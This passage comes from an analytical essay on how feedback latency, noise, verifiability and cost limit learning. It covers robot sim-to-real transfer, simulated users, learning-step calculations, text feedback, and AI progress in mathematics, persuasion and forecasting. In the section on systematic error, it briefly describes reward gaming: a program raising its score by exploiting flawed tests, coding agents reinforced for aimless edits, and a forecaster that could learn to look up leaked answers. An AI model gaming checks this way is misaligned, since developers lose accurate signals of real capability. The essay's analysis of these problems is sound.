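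Wider ranges are more likely to include the real world, but they also make the problem harder. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the bound for uniform randomization grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidate simulators. The paper studies a method that first fits the ranges to recorded data from the real system, so the policy trains mainly in plausible simulations.

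OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in this way in 2019. The training software widened the ranges automatically as the policy improved, and the policy had a memory. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the hand solved the cube in 20% of attempts from the hardest positions and 60% of attempts from positions that needed 15 turns.

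Developers can also continue training on the real robot. This fine-tuning requires the policy from simulation to be safe enough to run and to succeed often enough to learn from. It corrects errors that nobody has identified, but every trial takes time and wears out parts. With only a few trials, the policy may adapt only to one table or one day's lighting.

A learned residual model uses real data to correct the simulator instead of the policy. Developers record what the robot does, calculate what the simulator would have predicted, and train a model of the difference:

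corrected prediction = simulator's prediction + learned correction

If the simulator repeatedly puts a drone 30 centimetres too far ahead after a sharp turn, the correction moves the drone back 30 centimetres. The policy can then practise in the corrected simulator as often as necessary. This method assumes the recordings cover the situations the new policy will reach. If the policy learns to turn more sharply than any recorded flight, developers need to collect more data and refit the correction.

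Developers at the University of Zurich used this method in 2023 for the racing drone Swift. They trained a policy in simulation, flew the drone on the real track, and modelled the errors in its predicted motion and position estimates. After further training with these corrections, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It still depended on the surroundings looking much as they had when the developers collected the data.

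Developers often combine these methods. In the humanoid training workflow *AGILE* (2026), the main problems were inaccurate models of motors and contact, and policies that demanded movements real motors couldn't follow. Randomization and limits on aggressive movements allowed all five tasks to transfer to real robots, but *AGILE* judged the transfer from demonstrations and didn't measure how much performance dropped between simulation and the real robots.

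### Robots tested in simulation and on hardware

Measuring the gap directly requires running the same policy in simulation and on a real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) did this for five policies, using a 3D-printed robot arm that costs about $120 to $150 in parts. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. Four of the policies were models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote control code and used one of the other four, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. Each policy attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on a real table.

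| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% |

The simulator ranked the policies correctly but overestimated all their scores, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Because the overestimate varied, subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated scores would not have predicted the real ones. In 57 cases, a policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the same arrangement in reality, while the reverse happened ten times.

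GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. Weighing the bin and correcting its weight in the simulator might have removed part of the gap.

The matching order is weaker evidence than it looks, because 45 real attempts per policy can't reliably separate policies this close together. GR00T N1.7 succeeded 11 times and π0.5 succeeded 8 times. By the sample-size formula, confirming a difference of that size would take about 590 attempts with each. The experiment also used only one arm in one room, and the same person operated the arm and scored the results.

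Other recent experiments show a similar pattern.

- *HuGo* (2026) used language models to write control programs for a humanoid robot, then ran the three best programs for each of two tasks on the real machine. The most successful program for each task succeeded in 93.3% and 66.7% of 15 trials, close to its simulated result. Some of the others did worse than in simulation, mainly because of differences in contact and in how accurately the robot followed commands.
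- *LocoManiLab* (2026) found the same overall order for three humanoid policies in simulation and on hardware, but two of them changed places when the task was carrying a cup. Each had only ten hardware trials per task, so chance could explain the reversal. Its developers also trained separate policies for simulation and hardware, so the comparison tests whether the same methods do well in both, not whether a policy transfers.
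- In *H2RBench* (2026), simulated success strongly predicted real success across four training methods and four tasks.

A simulator that agrees with reality in one set-up may not in another. Hickok cites a study of five policies with 1,115 real attempts in which SIMPLER, an established simulator for evaluating robots, agreed only weakly with the real ranking. Success rates can also hide important differences. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey, points out that two policies with the same success rate can differ in robustness, and that some of their failures may be critical.

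Simulated data can still be better than real data for training if there is much more of it. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained policies in simulation and tested each one in 120 trials on real robot arms, in four environments at two institutions. One policy performed significantly better than an existing policy that had the same architecture but was trained on real demonstrations, so the difference came from the training data rather than the design of the model. Hickok reports that the project's success rate on real pick-and-place tasks reached 79.2%.

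### Learned world models

In a conventional simulator, engineers write the equations. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next, often as video. It can represent things that are hard to describe in equations, such as how pedestrians behave, but it may learn patterns that look right and are physically wrong.

In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) announced a world model for driving based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. Engineers can change the weather, move other vehicles, or ask what would have happened if the car had driven on instead of giving way. They can also simulate events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado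 or an elephant on the road.

Waymo reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles on public roads and billions of miles in simulation. It has therefore simulated at least ten times as many miles as it has driven, and a far larger share of the simulated miles can involve rare dangers. But its announcement gives no figures on how closely the simulated events match real ones, and rare events are the hardest to check because there are few real recordings to compare them with. Waymo acknowledges that long scenes are harder to simulate with stable quality, as one would expect when small errors accumulate.

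Simulated miles also can't establish how often a car kills people. A simulator could run the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation very quickly, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulator's model of what causes fatal crashes.

### Where simulators are missing or poor

Robots and cars are easier to simulate than living bodies, because people understand their mechanics well and can measure most of what matters, while much of how bodies work is unknown. A simulator built in the 1980s might have included the assumption that suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths. It would then have predicted that the drugs in the arrhythmia trial would save lives, but those drugs killed patients.

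In markets, a learner's own actions change the system. A trading firm can replay last year's prices and calculate what its strategy would have earned, but the recording doesn't show how other traders would have reacted to its orders. If the strategy involves buying a large share of the available stock, those orders would have raised the price, and the replay would overstate the profit.

Institutions have the same problem with much less data. A government can't rerun a tax reform thousands of times. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. A simulator fitted to data from the old rules can therefore mispredict the effects of changing them.

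### Simulated people

Language models can now simulate the other person in a conversation, which no earlier simulator did well. Developers use them as simulated customers to test AI agents, and researchers use them in place of survey respondents. If the models respond as people would, both uses provide a much faster and cheaper substitute for human feedback.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and simulated customers on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail customers' requests. 451 people and 31 language models played the customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

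The simulated customers were easier to help than real ones. They tended to give all the relevant details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. An agent trained with such customers might never learn to ask for a missing order number or deal with an annoyed customer.

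More capable models were not reliably more realistic. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one model to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score on a 50-task test fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

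Simulation can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) grouped 18 retail tasks by how often an older agent had completed them with simulated users. On tasks it had never completed in five simulated runs, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks it had completed in three of five runs (60%), it succeeded with only 39.0%. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty, so part of the gap between simulated and real results may be due to chance.

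The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, changing the simulated user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference as large as many improvements developers might hope to detect.

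Simulating a particular person is harder still. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to answer new ones as that person would. Across 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the "twins'" answers and the real people's was about 0.20. The table shows how close the answers were on average, where 1 means a perfect match.

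| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, answers chosen at random | 0.629 |
| None, the model's own answers | 0.734 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 |

Most of the apparent accuracy therefore required no knowledge of the individual. The detailed answers did help show how people differed from one another, since demographic facts alone gave a correlation of only 0.145.

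The twins were not much better at predicting averages. Their average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average is about as accurate as the average answer of ten real people. Adding more twins would not help, because the error is systematic.

Earlier studies of digital twins were more favourable. In one, the twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked the same questions again. Peng and colleagues suggest that those tests relied on well-known surveys and experiments that the models may have seen in training. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), a study of trust in the health care system, simulated respondents reproduced the main demographic patterns, but their answers clustered around the middle of the scale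 far more than real people's did.

### Whether better simulators could replace physical trials

Optimists can point out that world models learn from ordinary video, which is plentiful and requires no trials. A model trained on videos of millions of falling objects may need only a few recordings from a particular robot to predict what that robot will do. *MolmoB0T* shows that policies can already learn useful skills without real demonstrations. Even Narayanan accepts that convincing simulations would weaken his speed-limit argument.

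Sceptics reply that someone still has to check whether a simulation is accurate or merely convincing. Hickok cites evidence that released world models, when used to judge robots' attempts, often predict success for attempts that failed. Like any surrogate, a simulator has to be tested against the real outcomes it stands in for.

Checking a simulator takes far fewer real trials than training without one. Suppose a simulator predicts that a policy will succeed half the time. By the reasoning behind the sample-size formula, about 200 real trials are enough to detect an error of ten percentage points, and about 4,900 are enough to detect an error of two. Even a simulator that fails this test may rank policies well enough to screen them before real trials. For conversational agents, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing many agents using simulated users, then having people test a smaller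 set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

A check of a simulator against real-world results applies only to the policies and conditions it covered. Further training may lead the policy into situations where the simulator is wrong, so developers have to repeat the check after each large change. This might take a few days for a robot arm, but if a simulator predicted whether patients would survive for two years, each check on a new kind of drug would take at least two years.

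## How many learning steps each dimension allows

Latency, noise, random errors in the check and cost all limit learning, and a single calculation can show which limits it most. The illustrative calculation below is useful for estimating orders of magnitude, not for forecasting.

R = time available ÷ latency

N = the smaller of budget ÷ cost per trial and R × parallel capacity

C = N × J² × Δ² ÷ (31.4 × σ²)

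R is the number of rounds. N is the total number of trials, and the parallel capacity is how many the learner can run in one round. C is the number of two-way comparisons the learner can resolve, each testing whether a new policy beats the old one by Δ when single results vary by σ. The 31.4 is twice the 15.7 in the sample-size formula because each comparison needs trials of both policies. J² allows for random errors in the check.

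The number of successive improvements can't exceed the smaller of R and C, because each improvement has to wait for the result of the last one and the learner has to be able to tell that it is an improvement. The real number will be lower, since many candidates are no better than what the learner already has. R matters less when every option exists from the start. Gao and colleagues showed that a few large rounds are nearly enough in that case.

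### Inputs for five domains

| Domain | Time | Latency | Budget | Cost per trial | Most trials per round | Δ ÷ σ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-tested code | 6 days | 43 minutes | $18,400 | $0.18 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Essay judging | 250 days | 1 day | $100,000 | $5 | 600 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Advertising tests | 1 year | 2 weeks | $2.8 million | $0.07 | 2 million | 0.00093 | 1 |
| Phase 3 drug trials | 10 years | 2.88 years | $708 million | $40,000 | 921 | 0.2 | 1 |
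| Frontier training runs | 2 years | 3 months | $1 billion | $100 million | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The code figures come from Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes training a 32-billion-parameter model to repair software in six days on 64 processors. The model was updated 200 times, once every 43 minutes, with each update based on 512 attempts. The run would cost about $18,400 at $2 per processor-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own run. The system handled thousands of attempts at a time when several experiments were running, so the table allows 5,000. The gap of five percentage points is an assumption, and J is the value for the rule-based mathematics checker described earlier.

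For essays, the judges' speed, their price and the ten-point gap are assumptions. J is derived from the kappa of 0.41 among trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary excerpts. Kappa equals J² if judges err independently and equally often in both directions, and half the essays are good.

The advertising row uses the typical campaign in Lewis and Rao, with a budget equal to the combined spending in their 25 experiments. The average cost is $0.07 per person because half the people see no ads. The gap is the $0.07 difference in sales per person between a 25% return and breaking even.

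For drugs, each patient counts as one trial. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* cites a median phase III length of 2.88 years and a median of 921 patients from one industry dataset, and assumes a cost of $40,000 per patient. The budget is Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues' (2025) estimate of the median cost of developing a new drug, from *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*. It is generous because it includes an allowance for failed drugs and the cost of capital. The gap of ten percentage points in the share of patients who do well is an assumption.

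Almost everything in the last row is an assumption. It describes a developer looking for two-point gains on an average of several benchmarks, where repeated runs differ by about one point, as in *OpenThoughts-Agent*.

### Which limit binds

| Domain | Rounds, R | Trials, N | Trials per comparison | Comparisons, C | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-tested code | 200 | 102,400 | 3,900 | 26 | Budget and noise |
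| Essay judging | 250 | 20,000 | 1,900 | 10 | Budget, noise and judges' errors |
| Advertising tests | 26 | 40 million | 36 million | 1.1 | Noise |
| Phase 3 drug trials | 3 | 2,763 | 785 | 3.5 | Rounds |
| Frontier training runs | 8 | 10 | 7.9 | 1.3 | Cost per run |

The advertiser can resolve one comparison with 40 million trials, while the drug company can resolve three with fewer than 3,000. Ranking the two domains by number of trials alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

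Which limit applies also depends on what the learner wants to know. If the advertiser only asks whether a campaign with a 25% return has any effect, the gap is $0.35 and each comparison takes about 1.4 million people. C rises to 28, so the 26 rounds become the limit. Lewis and Rao calculate that a single experiment with 2 million people, half of whom see the ads, would detect such an effect about 95% of the time in a one-sided test.

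In drug trials, C is close to R because companies usually make a trial just large enough to answer one question, and they may not get many chances to ask another. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) examined pivotal trials, the ones on which the FDA mainly bases its decisions. Among approvals from 2015 to 2017 with complete data, only 53% of the approved uses were based on two or more pivotal trials.

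### What a tenfold improvement buys

The next table gives the smaller of R and C, rounded down, with only one change made at a time. J can't exceed 1, so the last column is for a perfect check instead of a tenfold improvement.

| Domain | Now | Latency ÷ 10 | Cost ÷ 10 | Variance ÷ 10 | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-tested code | 26 | 26 | 200 | 200 | 32 |
| Essay judging | 10 | 10 | 78 | 104 | 25 |
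| Advertising tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Phase 3 drug trials | 3 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Frontier training runs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Making drug trials ten times cheaper doesn't allow more rounds, because the company still has time for only three. Making them ten times shorter raises the limit to 22 rounds. Neither faster results nor cheaper advertising helps the advertiser, because each campaign can reach only 2 million people.

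Even easing the main limit seldom brings a tenfold gain, because another limit soon takes over. If drug trials were faster, the budget would run out after 17,700 patients. If attempts at code were cheaper, the limit would be 200 rounds. Frontier runs gain most from lower variance, but the developer is then limited to eight rounds.

### Trading one dimension for another

Within C, a learner can make up for weakness in one factor with strength in another. Running ten times as many trials helps as much as cutting the variance to a tenth or making the gap about 3.2 times as large. Developers can use these equivalences to decide where to spend money.

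For instance, an essay-judging project could have three judges mark each essay and take the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, this raises J from 0.64 to about 0.83, and each essay provides about 1.7 times as much information, but it takes three times as much judging. When essays cost almost nothing to produce, it is better to have the three judges mark three different essays. Pooling verdicts becomes worthwhile only when producing an attempt costs more than about twice as much as judging it, as it might for a novel.

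Extra trials can't replace a missing round, but a surrogate can provide more rounds with a lower J. In Zhang and colleagues' sample from 2015 to 2017, pivotal trials measured their main outcome after a median of 24 weeks, and 59% of them used a surrogate. Ignoring enrolment time, a company could fit 21 rounds of 24 weeks into ten years. With a J of 0.5, it could resolve five comparisons using the surrogate, compared with three using the late outcome. With a J of 0.3, the surrogate would resolve only two, so waiting for the late outcome would be better. This calculation assumes that the surrogate's errors are random, which they were not in the arrhythmia trial.

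### Why systematic error needs a separate limit

Systematic error limits how far a learner can usefully raise the score, whatever N is, so it doesn't belong in J. Suppose each step raises a program's score by five points, but part of the rise comes from exploiting a flaw in the tests: half a point in the first step, one point in the second, and so on. The first step makes the program 4.5 points better, the ninth half a point better, and the tenth no better. After that, the score keeps rising while the program gets worse. The best stopping point is around the tenth step, so a budget for more steps doesn't help.

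A developer can't determine where that point is from R, N or C, and can find it only by occasionally using a better check.

Together AI encountered this kind of error even though the tests could be right. An agent would sometimes produce a correct fix without realising it, then change unrelated files until it ran out of time or steps. Rewarding these attempts also reinforced the aimless editing, and performance eventually collapsed as the habit built up. Together AI solved this by excluding every attempt that hit a limit, so agents earned rewards only when they deliberately submitted their work.

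### How far the assumptions hold

The calculation keeps the gap fixed, but improvements usually get smaller as a policy gets better. Suppose the first improvement in the code example adds five points and each later one is 20% smaller than the one before. Each comparison then takes about 1.6 times as many trials as the previous one. The budget covers six comparisons instead of 26, and if all six succeed, they add about 18 points in total. Ten times as many trials would cover 11 comparisons but raise the total to only about 23 points.

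It also assumes that trials are independent. Together AI ran eight attempts at each of 64 problems per update, and attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The effective number of trials is

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per problem and ρ is the correlation between them. With eight attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the 102,400 attempts are worth about 23,000 independent ones, and C falls from 26 to about six. Giving both policies the same problems would reduce this loss.

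C underestimates how many useful updates a policy-gradient learner can make. DeepSWE's success rate rose from 23% to 42% over 200 updates, or about 0.1 percentage points per update. Confirming a single gain of that size would take about 8.7 million attempts even with a perfect check, 85 times as many as the whole run used. The model improved anyway because random errors in the updates partly cancelled. C is therefore better understood as the number of decisions a developer can make with confidence.

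### Learning from words as well as scores

The calculation also assumes that the learner takes only a score from each trial. But a program that fails its tests often produces an error message, and an editor who rejects an essay can say what is wrong with it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much such information can help. The learner in the paper has to find a hidden solution with L steps and a fixed number of options for each. The paper's measure of difficulty is roughly the longest series of attempts in which every attempt could still reveal something new about the reward. The table applies the paper's upper bounds to 20 steps with ten options each, leaving out constant factors.

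| Feedback after each attempt | How difficulty grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | Options to the power L | 10^20 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | Options × L | 200 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 20 |
| The whole solution | Constant | 1 |

Pointing to the first mistake is enough to remove the exponential growth. This result assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is unbiased.

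Experiments with language models show smaller but still large savings. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. A language model reads a few attempts along with comments such as error messages, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. If the new version does better on those tasks, the system tests it on a larger validation set and keeps it as a candidate for further changes.

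Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using an eight-billion-parameter model. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task and raised the average score by 3.7 points. GEPA raised it by 9.6 points with about 3,900 attempts on average, and it matched GRPO's best validation scores after 243 to 1,179 attempts. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. But GRPO gained just one point on one task and lost one on another, so a better GRPO set-up might have narrowed the difference.

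GEPA used most of its attempts for validation. On four of the tasks, it had learned from only 6 to 179 attempts by the time it matched GRPO. Written feedback can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to find a promising change, but confirming that the change helps still requires averaging noisy scores.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number further. Instructions that GEPA had written for the eight-billion-parameter model raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points without any optimisation on that model. Optimising directly for GPT-4.1 Mini raised it by 12.2 points. About three quarters of the gain therefore carried over, though both models were doing the same tasks.

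Written feedback can also change a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) has the model recalculate the probability of each token in its attempt after seeing the error message. A token gets positive credit if its probability rises and negative credit if it falls. This provides a separate signal for every token without generating new answers. On competitive programming problems, the method reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts and went on to score 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The advantage was larger for larger models, which are better at using the feedback.

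A model that learns to respond to criticism may not do better on its first attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, with a critique in between, mostly improved the second attempt. They therefore trained the model either to produce the revised answer on its first attempt or to predict the critique. Both methods beat GRPO on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. They could help most with writing, because scores from human judges are expensive and contain many errors. However, a critique from a judge with the wrong taste would mislead the model in more detail than a score could.

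The quality of the criticism matters a great deal. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained by reinforcement learning without critiques scored 36.6% on MATH-500. Adding critiques from a language model not trained as a critic raised the score to only 39.6%. The score reached 46.6% when they trained the critic together with the model and rewarded it for critiques that led to better answers.

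## Whether the four dimensions predict where AI has advanced

Psychologists have similarly asked why some professionals become skilled through experience while others only become more confident. Their answers give some idea of what to expect from AI, and the speed of feedback alone doesn't explain human skill either.

### When people learn from experience

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful and people can link it to the actions that produced it, and wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example of a wicked environment is an early 20th-century physician in New York who believed he could recognise early typhoid fever by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions were always right, because his unwashed hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

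The physician's feedback was plentiful, consistent and free. It misled him because his own examination caused the illness he predicted, so examining more patients would only have made him more confident.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the situation in which a person learns with the one in which they use what they learned. The environment is still kind if the two differ only by chance, but it is wicked if they differ systematically, and then a larger sample might not help. For example, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed. If the company also gives its new employees excellent mentors, the test will look better than it is. The distinction between kind and wicked environments is close to the one between random and systematic errors in a verifier.

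Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled firefighters and nurses, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two main conditions they agreed on. The environment must offer valid cues, which reliably predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Rapid feedback has low latency, and unequivocal feedback is easy to verify. Cue validity relates to noise because it determines how much remains unpredictable even to someone who reads every cue correctly.

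The ratings below apply latency, noise and verifiability to cases that psychologists discuss. They leave out cost, which is low for a single prediction in every case.

| Task | Latency | Outcome noise | Verifiability | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rain for tomorrow | One day | Moderate | High | High |
| Playing poker | Minutes | High for one hand | High | High |
| Predicting changes in share prices | Seconds to days | Extreme | High | Almost none |
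| Forecasting politics years ahead | Years | Extreme | Often low | No better than newspaper readers |
| Diagnosing typhoid by touch | Days to weeks | Low | Very low | Illusory |

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, contrast weather forecasters with political ones. When American meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained about 90% of the time, and they found out within a day whether it had. By the reasoning behind the sample-size formula, a forecaster needs about 85 such forecasts to detect that events they call 90% likely happen only 80% of the time. A political forecaster predicting five years ahead would have to wait at least five years for the same evidence. Many of those predictions would also depend on the same few events, so 85 of them would provide less evidence than 85 independent ones.

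Political forecasting is worse than weather forecasting on latency, noise and verifiability, so comparing the two can't show which of them matters most. Kahneman and Klein blame noise, because they think history is too complex for anyone to predict far ahead. If they are right, getting results overnight would not make political forecasters any better.

Share prices separate the dimensions better. Traders get exact results within seconds, yet Kahneman and Klein treat predicting the price of an individual stock as practically impossible. A trader who correctly predicted the direction of a price on 51% of days would need about 19,600 trading days, or 78 years, to show that this was better than chance.

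Noise may hinder machines less than it hinders people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. The formulas often made mistakes, but they used weak cues consistently, and statistical analysis can find patterns too faint for a person to notice. AI could therefore advance in noisy fields where people learn little from experience, provided it has enough trials and the feedback has no systematic error.

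### Mathematics, code and research

Feedback in mathematics should allow rapid progress. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

The two scores come from different versions of the test, the original with 50 problems and a corrected one with 43. Epoch AI's update fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If that share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to pass, a perfect model could still have scored 58%, so the errors can't explain most of the rise.

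Easy checking doesn't guarantee success. Lean can check proofs for the 68 open Erdős problems described earlier, but Astra solved only five of them. Wei's law is hard to refute with such cases because it applies only to solvable tasks, and a defender could say that the remaining problems are not yet solvable.

AI has more trouble with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

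This fits the prediction, since a program can often check whether code runs, but only an expert can judge whether an experiment answers an interesting question. A research project is also slower and more expensive than a coding exercise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verifiability.

The rejections alone are weak evidence, because if a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two typical papers will both be rejected 56% of the time. The original authors knew the questions unusually well, but they may also have favoured their own approach. The lack of progress on the questions is more informative, but it comes from only two projects.

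### Persuasion

Researchers can easily measure the effects of persuasion without judging whether the argument was good. They can ask people how strongly they agree with a policy before and after they talk to a persuader.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first two, participants rated their agreement with British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved them.

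| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the last experiment, participants could give real money to the charity Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

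The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prompted to provide information. This had been the best strategy in earlier experiments, so feedback on persuasion helped, but through a few instructions in the prompt rather than through training.

Much of the AI's advantage came from writing quickly and at length. In the first experiment, the models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it no longer beat the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world, but it still matched them.

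General language ability and broad knowledge seem to explain these results better than practice at persuasion. But training on human preferences may also have taught the models to sound convincing, since raters could favour convincing answers. The experiments can't separate these two explanations.

The debaters learned little from feedback. A coaching tool showed them how far each earlier conversation had moved the other person and what the AI would have written instead. After two four-hour sessions, their average effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Noise may be part of the reason. If opinion change had a standard deviation of 15 points across conversations, a debater would need about 880 conversations with each of two approaches to detect a two-point difference between them. Each debater had only about 20 past conversations to learn from. A company with thousands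 of participants could collect that much data in a day.

### Forecasts and proteins

In 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, even though forecasting also seems a poor fit for fast learning because many questions take months or years to resolve.

One win is limited evidence that a forecaster is better than its rivals. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and a rival is off by ten percentage points each time. If the events are all about 50% likely and forecasts are scored by squared error, it takes about 780 independent questions to tell the two apart reliably, more than a single season is likely to include. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that language models are ahead of the median member of the public but still about 20% behind the best human forecasters.

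A developer can train a forecasting model on past events instead of waiting for future ones. Millions of past events have known outcomes, and a model whose training data ends in January can practise on questions that were resolved in March, with each answer available at once. However, if the model can search the web and finds a later article that reveals the outcome, it will learn to look for leaked answers instead of forecasting. Using past events therefore shortens the latency, but the developer must guard against this systematic error in the check.

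Determining a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best programs scored about 40 out of 100 at predicting the hardest shapes. By 2020 AlphaFold scored nearly 90, after training on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades. The laboratories had already spent the time and money to measure these structures, so DeepMind could check each training prediction immediately.

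Latency therefore predicts progress poorly when a large record of results already exists. It matters much more when the learner proposes something new, such as an untested drug, because no record shows what that drug would do. Long-range political forecasts are in between. Past elections can supply practice questions, but there are far fewer elections than proteins, and the causes of one election may not apply to the next.

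### How far skills transfer

AI could also advance in a field with poor feedback by transferring skills from a field with good feedback. A model might learn to plan, notice mistakes and test its assumptions while solving mathematics problems, then use those skills in law or management.

Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They examined more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields. They also trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while those trained on written solutions often lost general abilities.

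This is encouraging for transfer, and it suggests that the training method matters. But programs could also score the other tasks, so the experiments don't show that training on mathematics improves novel writing or business strategy. The engineering ability of Kirgis and colleagues' agents was not enough to answer the research questions, which is a reason not to assume such transfer.

Reinforcement learning may also fail to select the skills that would transfer best. Suppose a model uses a shortcut that suits one type of problem in 10% of its attempts and a more general method in 0.1%. Both give the right answer, so the verifier gives both the same reward. Training therefore reinforces the shortcut about 100 times as often at first, and may stop the model using the general method before it has had much chance to learn it.

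People don't transfer expertise easily either. Larrick and Feiler report that superior performance in one field seldom carries over to another, so a chess master has no special talent for detecting fraud. But people do pass on knowledge. Medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone, so they don't have to discover each treatment by trial and error. Pretraining gives language models a similar head start, and this shared knowledge could explain the persuasion results without any transfer from mathematics or code.

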